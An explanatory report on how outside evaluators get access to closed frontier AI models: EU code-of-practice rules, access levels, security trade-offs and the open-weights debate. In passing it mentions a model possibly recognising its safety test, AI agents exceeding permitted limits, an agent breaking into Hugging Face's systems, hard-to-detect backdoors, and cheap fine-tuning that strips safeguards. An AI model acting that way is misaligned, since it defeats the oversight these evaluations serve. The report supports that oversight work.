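Such proofs suit an auditor who wants to confirm a specific claim, but they are less useful to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. A proven score on a bad test is also still poor evidence of safety. The proofs take a lot of computing, too. GPT-3 performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for every token, about two for each weight, and the proof has to account for all of them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists zero-knowledge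 proofs and enclaves as tools that could allow deeper access, but says they probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. *Attestable Audits* suggests using enclaves for guarantees similar to those of a zero-knowledge proof, but this again requires trusting the enclave's manufacturer.

### What still keeps outsiders away from closed models?

None of these projects let outsiders see the internals of a leading closed model, though some outsiders may have done so by private arrangement. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that leading developers sometimes give METR and the American and British government institutes more access than customers get, but don't say whether this has included activations. According to *Double Blind Evals*, some evaluators receive direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, including tests that read activations. These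 tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees, and a university researcher without such ties has no way to apply.

One obstacle is that developers want to protect a model's design as well as its weights, and a researcher who reads activations layer by layer will learn a lot about that design. NDIF's users don't face this obstacle because they study open models, whose designs are already public.

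Another difficulty is the work required of people on both sides. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck. Code review is likely to be even harder for research on internals, because each experiment may need new code and the reviewer has to judge what the results could reveal.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want leading companies to start piloting them. In the meantime, a company could show some of its most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This would serve few researchers, but it needs no new technology.

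Beers and Toner were more optimistic in early 2025, writing that owners could "no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing access. That was premature for model internals, since their evidence came from recommendation logs and the trial with GPT-2. Eighteen months later, Google and AVERI still had to leave some code unchecked, even in a test that involved only prompts and replies. Beers and Toner also point out that better technology does not make a company willing to use it. In OpenMined's deployments up to then, the owner could refuse any question, and Beers and Toner want laws that would require owners to accept important research they would rather decline.

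## How did access for outside evaluators enter rules and standards?

Until recently, outsiders could test a closed model before its release only if the developer invited them. Developers still choose their testers, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to question companies about outside testing of their most advanced models. The rules that allow this followed several years of voluntary promises, and they leave much for companies and evaluators to dispute.

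### Promises and private agreements

Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the commitments include external evaluations. However, they are voluntary, and each company decides which evaluators get access and what they can see. The commitments do not use the term "structured access".

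Governments also set up their own testing bodies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with developers. Developers have sometimes given the two institutes extensive access. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

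According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice on how to comply. Companies can sign the code or show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. The experts who led the work on safety assumed that these obligations would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

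The first draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported. Industry objected when a draft proposed giving evaluators unrestricted access on request, because companies normally gave access to a few chosen assessors under strict confidentiality.

The final text of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is more flexible. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test a model before release. They must give these evaluators "adequate access to the model", "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and the model's written reasoning. (Logits are the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token.) Evaluators should also get the version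 with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. They need enough information, computing power and time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without their permission.

A company can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

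After a model's release, the code requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can do this through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. All of these except publishing the weights can be forms of structured access. The code also lists limiting an API to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. The code therefore adopts the practice, but none of these provisions uses the term "structured access", so they are not evidence that its drafters took the idea from Shevlane.

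### Who signed, and who checks?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Outsiders still use the code to assess companies that did not sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's provisions with models from eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

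The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also request access to a model through an API or other technical means, which would be structured access that a developer could not lawfully refuse.

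The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received them.

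In September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also working on secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December, reports a fine or a decision on whether a company gave evaluators enough access.

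### What counts as "appropriate"?

Any such decision would depend on the meaning of "appropriate". The code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Best practices are the methods that providers of such models accept as best at the time. The state of the art goes beyond best practices, and more innovative processes go beyond the state of the art.

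A company that lets evaluators send only prompts could therefore argue that its competitors do the same. An evaluator who wants to see activations could reply that the state of the art calls for them. The lowest standard is also partly circular, because the companies subject to it determine what it is. The code's introduction favours the evaluator somewhat. Under it, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Companies must also record why they chose a standard and show the AI Office their reasons on request.

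In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and four colleagues proposed a more precise reading. They cite Shevlane and call their scheme a taxonomy of structured access. They separate what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels and match each level to one of the code's standards. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

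| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Black-box: prompts, replies and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters that can be switched off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | White-box: adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
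| Information | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and safety training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
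| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than ordinary customers get. Customers do not normally get a version of the model without refusal training, and they cannot switch off a company's filters.

AL2 can make some measurements far cheaper. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question, and the true probability is 1%. After *n* sampled answers, the standard error as a share of the true figure is

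√(0.99 ÷ (0.01 × *n*)) = √(99 ÷ *n*).

Reducing it to a tenth takes about 9,900 answers. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can read the figure from a single run. This works less well for long answers, which a model can word in many ways, or for models that reason at length before they answer.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a company in a hurry could partly make up for a short test by offering this kind of access. But the three aspects are not interchangeable. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find with prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Extra documents also help little if the evaluator has no time to read them.

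The way Charnock and colleagues match levels to standards is less secure than the levels themselves. They call AL2 the state of the art partly because OpenAI offered fine-tuning and token probabilities in 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn or restricted much of this for ordinary customers, though it could still offer these features to a few evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within companies' reach. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models. However, *Double Blind Evals*, the later paper on Google's enclave test, reports that some evaluators have had such access. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information and acknowledge that companies may provide more access than they disclose.

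### One model measured against the levels

Outside evaluators had less time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, than AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues cite the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. They write that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. Even a full week has only five business days, a quarter of what AL1 calls for.

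They also cite the system card as evidence that black-box testing before release is normal practice. The depth of model access was therefore about right for AL1, but they do not report which of the special versions and filter controls the evaluators had, or how much Anthropic told them.

The test shows why time and information matter to evaluators. Apollo found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full reports and transcripts of a company's internal tests could help evaluators judge whether a model is behaving well or has merely recognised the test. These documents are part of AL3 access, and an evaluator with only a few days could hardly have studied them.

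The short test did not necessarily breach the code. The code gives 20 days only as an example of what is appropriate, although Charnock and colleagues sometimes call it a requirement. An exception might also have applied, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. AL1 may also be stricter than best practice, if best practice means what companies accept among themselves. Anthropic had given evaluators just one week with Claude Sonnet 4 too, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had offered more than 20 business days.

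### Standards for evaluators and auditors

Evaluators have also written their own rules. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a new group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This ties access to the question under study without using Shevlane's term, but "sufficient" is almost as open to dispute as "appropriate". The forum recommends fine-tuning access when a model's users can also fine-tune it. It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where these are relevant.

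Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation rather than only test its models, because a company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally or by failing to protect a model's weights. Auditors would interview staff and read governance records as well as test models. Their findings would lapse when the conditions behind them changed, for instance after a major update.

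The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe the access a company gives an evaluator. Deep access does not guarantee a reliable conclusion if the auditor is incompetent or depends on the company for money. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest assurance level, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. They say the most advanced companies should aim for the second level soon, which would mean more access to non-public information and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. In their summary, they call for "deep, secure access" and do not mention structured access.

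Hurel and colleagues approach the subject from the security side. They wrote their framework, published in May 2026, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total, including staff from AI companies. They adopt AL1 to AL3 in the hope that developers, evaluators and governments will use the same terms.

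The meanings of these terms have already begun to change, however. Charnock and colleagues include a model's raw reasoning and its system prompt in AL1, while the RUSI framework puts both in AL2. Under the RUSI version, a company could claim to have provided AL1 after showing evaluators little more than final answers and basic documentation.

The RUSI framework mentions "structured access agreements" once and cites Bucknall and Trager but not Shevlane. Trager contributed to the framework, and he and Bucknall both helped write the auditing paper. Charnock and colleagues thank Bucknall for his comments. Shevlane's idea seems to have reached this work largely through researchers who had built on it, even where the work doesn't mention him or use his term.

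### Leaks and staff time

Companies have two main reasons to resist deeper access. The first is security. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat those filters, and that knowledge could leak. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Hurel and colleagues rate these dangers for different kinds of access. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly to an attack. The table gives part of their results.

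| What an evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and see outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They still show that danger does not simply rise with depth of access. Someone who only wants to get round a model's safeguards can do a lot with prompts, which every customer can use.

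Most of the real incidents in the framework did not involve outside evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of the weights for its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a reason to be careful about handing out weights, but it is much weaker evidence that letting evaluators work through an interface is risky.

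The proposed remedies mostly come from other industries. Companies can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically and reach only the material needed for a particular test. They can also log evaluators' sessions, keep sensitive documents in a supervised reading room, use confidentiality agreements, and protect the weights with secure enclaves. The RUSI framework also proposes checking an evaluator's security before granting access. This check is sensible, but small non-profits may find it harder to pass than large consultancies.

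The other objection is that giving evaluators this access takes staff time. Several of the remedies for leaks add to the work, because someone has to set up the accounts, read the logs and supervise the room. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Neither they nor Hurel and colleagues estimate the hours involved. Charnock and colleagues note that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, and infer that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. But this shows only that companies find the present, limited tests worthwhile, and they might not think the same of a month-long test with access to the model's internals.

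### Protecting people who report faults

Evaluators also need to be able to test models and publish unfavorable findings without being punished. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which many safety tests involve, so researchers without special permission may lose their accounts or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith.

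Companies that sign the EU code may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who test their models after release. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. This procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, though a company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

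This protection is written for evaluators the company has selected under its own published criteria. It is less clear whether it would help a university researcher who finds a serious fault through an ordinary account. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They also warn against leaving nobody liable for harm. Hurel and colleagues suggest putting similar protection into evaluators' contracts, along with a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours.

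In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would put evaluators inside AI laboratories. They could examine sensitive material without taking it off the premises, and might see models that the company uses but never releases. But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their outlook or hope to join them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. Evaluators based inside a laboratory would need that safeguard at least as much as other auditors do.

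## Does restricting access help when similar models can be downloaded?

If evaluators find a dangerous capability in a hosted model, its developer can restrict or withdraw the model. That achieves much less when people can download another company's model with the same capability. Shevlane's argument assumed that such capabilities were scarce, and critics of restriction doubt that they are. Structured access has still changed the dispute over open-weight models, because people who think a model is too dangerous to publish can now propose controlled access instead of secrecy.

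### Between open and closed

Irene Solaiman was first author on OpenAI's report about releasing GPT-2 in stages and later joined Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open-weight models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels of access, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at its first release |
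|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple page or chat window for prompts | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | A channel for software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 researchers |

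Solaiman cites Shevlane's chapter in describing the API level, which she considers well suited to structured access because outsiders can do research while the developer keeps track of them. More open release lets more people examine a system but leaves its developer with less control over the risks, while more closed release gives a few rich companies more power over how AI develops.

A developer may not be able to keep access to a model at the level it chose. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also warns that limiting downloads to approved people is unreliable, since researchers can pass copies to colleagues.

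The six levels aren't in strict order, because staged release describes timing. A developer could open an API in stages as easily as it could publish weights in stages. Kembery and colleagues later made a related objection to single scales of openness, that benefits and risks do not rise steadily along them. But the gradient showed that a developer unwilling to publish its weights still had several choices.

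### Available, but out of reach

A model's availability is also a poor guide to who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from practical accessibility, which it divides into resources (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skills) and utility (for instance, whether the model works well in the user's language).

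Their clearest example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. At its original precision the weights fill 810 GB, and the longest inputs need another 123 GB of working memory. The graphics chips in the example hold 80 GB each, so the user needs

(810 + 123) ÷ 80 ≈ 11.7,

or 12 chips. At about $25,000 each, they cost $300,000 before the user has bought a server to put them in.

A closed model with a chat window can be far more accessible than a model that users must download and host. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked an audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves, and far fewer had hosted one. She also pointed out that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT beforehand, which she attributed to the service's ease of use rather than anything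 special about the model.

But hardware is a weak barrier because people can rent it. Other companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, often cheaply. In early 2025, a million tokens of output cost $1.10 from DeepSeek's v3 model, $15 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $30 from GPT-4. DeepSeek also published smaller models, trained to imitate its larger one, that run on a personal computer. The newest open models can be much harder to run at home. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. If someone rents such a system, the company that owns the chips can at least see them, though Moonshot can't.

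### Can other arrangements provide the benefits of openness?

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, including Bucknall, made the fullest case for these intermediate options in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but did not say this of any existing model. They used Shevlane's term, cited his work and thanked him for comments.

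One argument for restricting access is that users of a hosted model can't avoid a safety patch by keeping the old version, as they can with a downloaded model. People who use ordinary software usually want the latest security patch because it protects them. But a safety patch for an AI model often removes something the model could do, so users who valued that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

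Seger and colleagues then examined three benefits that people expect from open models and asked how else developers could provide them.

| Benefit | How much publishing the weights helps | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Most with complex safety problems, where many testers may find what a few would miss | Research APIs or private downloads for vetted auditors, staged release, rewards for reporting faults |
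| Faster progress | A lot with new applications, less with safety research, and little at the frontier, where few people have enough computing power | Reviewed plug-ins, access for chosen research groups, large prizes for safety breakthroughs |
| Wider control over AI | Somewhat with who develops models, very little with who governs them | Citizens' assemblies, democratically selected oversight boards, regulation |

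The alternatives also have weaknesses, many of which Seger and colleagues identify. When OpenAI offered prizes for reports of faults in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 entries but learned little that its own testers had not already found. A developer that picks its auditors may pick lenient ones. Outside researchers may have what the paper calls "independence by permissions", free to reach their own conclusions but only on questions the developer's access rules let them study. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access.

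The case for keeping model weights private depends on developers providing substitutes for the benefits of openness. Research access has worsened since 2023, as OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn or restricted several API features that researchers wanted. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders lose the benefits of openness immediately, but the substitutes may come late or not at all.

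### Riskier than what?

The best-known reply came a few months later in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much danger a downloadable model adds beyond the danger already posed by closed models, web searches and older software. They call this added danger the marginal risk. They did not defend open release in every case.

In their account, open models are more widely accessible than closed ones, easier to customise, able to run on the user's own machines, impossible to recall and hard to monitor. The same properties often produce both the benefits and the dangers. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company, but it also lets a criminal use the model without the company noticing.

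To assess a particular kind of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues ask six questions:

1. Who would do the harm, and how?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend against the added risk?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

They applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken, but that these studies, on their own, did not show that open models had made society less safe. For example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

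Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. Many open image models run on a phone or laptop, so they thought it more practical to act against the fine-tuned models and the images than to try to stop the spread of general models.

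For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of early 2024 models to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI to find and fix the flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. The earlier judgment is little evidence of how risky it would be to publish a model of that strength.

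Marginal risk also depends on a baseline that changes as new models are released. Suppose each developer compares its new model with the best one people can already download. Each release may add only a little, yet after ten releases the public has capabilities that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step. The comparison is still the right one for a single developer deciding today, since withholding a model prevents no harm if people can already download an equivalent. It is less suitable for governments, which may be able to influence what all developers do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot deal with unforeseen dangers.

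### What did the American government do?

President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, conducted it and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* says the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep the option of doing so for some classes of model.

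In the meantime, NTIA wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. One thing to measure was how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones. The agency acknowledged the main problem with waiting, which is that evidence strong enough to justify restricting open weights might appear only after someone has built or released the dangerous model, when a restriction could be too late.

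The report also shows that Shevlane's term had reached a federal agency. It says that "multiple layers of structured access" can give different people different access at different times, such as by giving weights to vetted researchers but not the public. This use is looser than Shevlane's, because his definition requires that users cannot copy the model. The report's discussion of staged release quotes a sentence from Solaiman's 2023 paper. However, the agency did not recommend requiring developers to use structured access.

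American policy has since become more favourable to open models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July supported open-weight models while calling for stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that those controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. China promotes open-source AI abroad, and its domestic rules for public chatbots give it no way to recall copies in other countries.

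Shevlane valued hosting partly because it lets the developer withdraw a model to protect the public, but that power is a security risk to a government that depends on the model. A US national-security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or substantially changing systems that their missions rely on. It also lets agencies adapt commercial or open-source systems when standard commercial access is unsuitable.

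### How far behind are open models?

The lag that NTIA wanted to track has shortened. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In tests of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 6 to 10 months during 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026.

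Those tests cover only hacking, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the institute did not publish a breakdown by model for the 2025 figure. On general ability, Özcan and colleagues saw mixed signs in mid-2025. DeepSeek had narrowed the gap, but Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations.

Costs have also fallen. According to the UK institute's figures, reported in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices and leave out everything else an attacker needs, such as skilled people and access to a target.

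A customer refused access to a model on general sale may therefore be able to download a similar one only a few months later. But the institute compares open models with closed models that companies have released, so its figures exclude models that companies keep to themselves. If these are stronger than the models on sale, open developers need longer to match them, so restricting the most advanced models can achieve more than the figures suggest.

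### Whom does a restriction delay?

Some groups also wait longer than the average lag suggests. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute for a withheld model. A sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency or a large criminal group, might steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer ways to get round the restriction.

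In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance that a group has one after *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). If the developer publishes the weights, every group can have the capability immediately, and the chance of having it becomes 1. Publication therefore adds exp(−λ*t*) to a group's chance of having the capability after *t* years.

Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, publication has added exp(−0.95) = 0.39 to the attackers' chance and exp(−0.70) = 0.50 to the defenders'. It has added nearly 1 to the chance of casual misusers, who have no means of finding a substitute.

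| Time since publication | Added chance for sophisticated attackers | Added chance for defenders | Added chance for casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

On these figures, publication helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because many of those attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Publication could still be the worse choice, because the table shows who has a capability but not what they do with it. Suppose a capability does as much harm in the hands of a sophisticated attacker or a casual misuser as it prevents in the hands of a defender. After a year, publication has added 0.50 in benefit and 0.39 + 1 = 1.39 in harm. If casual misusers do only a tenth as much harm, the added harm falls to 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, almost equal to the benefit. Commey's comparison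 also subtracts something from the case for publication because nobody can recall published weights.

Commey acknowledges that the rates are also assumptions. No one has measured how quickly either group finds substitutes. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 0.82 to the attackers' chance after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders'.

Commey also compared four policies in a fuller simulation, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not odds. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the range and 32% when he widened it.

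The model's assumption that each group searches independently fits the present situation badly, because when Moonshot publishes an AI model, attackers, defenders and casual misusers can all download it on the same day. If a comparable open model usually appears within months, casual misusers do have a substitute, and one more open release adds far less than 1 to their chances. But this is only true because other developers keep publishing. If every leading developer held back, the figure of nearly 1 would be about right, so the effect of a restriction depends heavily on how many developers adopt it.

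A case from July 2026 shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's security team tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records away from other companies. The incident doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready for work they refuse.

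### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Some critics think restriction can make the remaining misuse harder to see. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to unauthorised tools, foreign providers and illegal supply chains, where nobody can audit their use. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is especially concerned about countries that cannot train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud centres, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Without open models, the rest would have to send their data abroad and depend on foreign companies.

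The evidence for displacement comes mostly from related subjects. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both concern people evading restrictions, but the smugglers wanted hardware and the employees were using tools that were already public, so neither shows what people do when a developer declines to publish a model's weights.

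Gomes also notes that keeping weights private does not by itself protect a model's safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. This is a good argument against careless hosting, but a developer that discovers the problem can check fine-tuning requests or close the service. EU law leaves a related gap for open models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but removing a published model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

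Gomes argues against restriction "without governed alternatives", but accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people where auditors can see them. Such services would be close to structured access with a public subsidy. Gomes prefers publishing weights widely and building controls into the chips that run them. This would take years because chips already in use lack such controls, and it would need international agreement on who may inspect the chips.

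### Opening models by degrees

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a model's degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Anyone could still download most models. A model that crossed a risk threshold but was valuable to science would go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank checks who may use its medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a "sandbox", a closed environment, without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

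This plan is attractive because it does not treat a small model for summarising emails like one that could help someone make a weapon. It also gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, since a safer model could be more widely available. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, so a company would not be the only judge of its own product.

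The sandbox is fully structured access, but the verified download is a weaker form. Once researchers have the weights, the developer depends on their honesty and computer security, and a single leak moves the model permanently into the open tier. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. Licences add little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's later models although the licence forbade it.

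A tier also binds only the developers that adopt it. In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on a combined measure of general ability. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 was not necessarily as risky. They use the contrast to argue for common standards, but it is also the strongest objection to their plan, because a company that follows the tiers may lose customers to one that does not, without making dangerous capabilities any harder to get.

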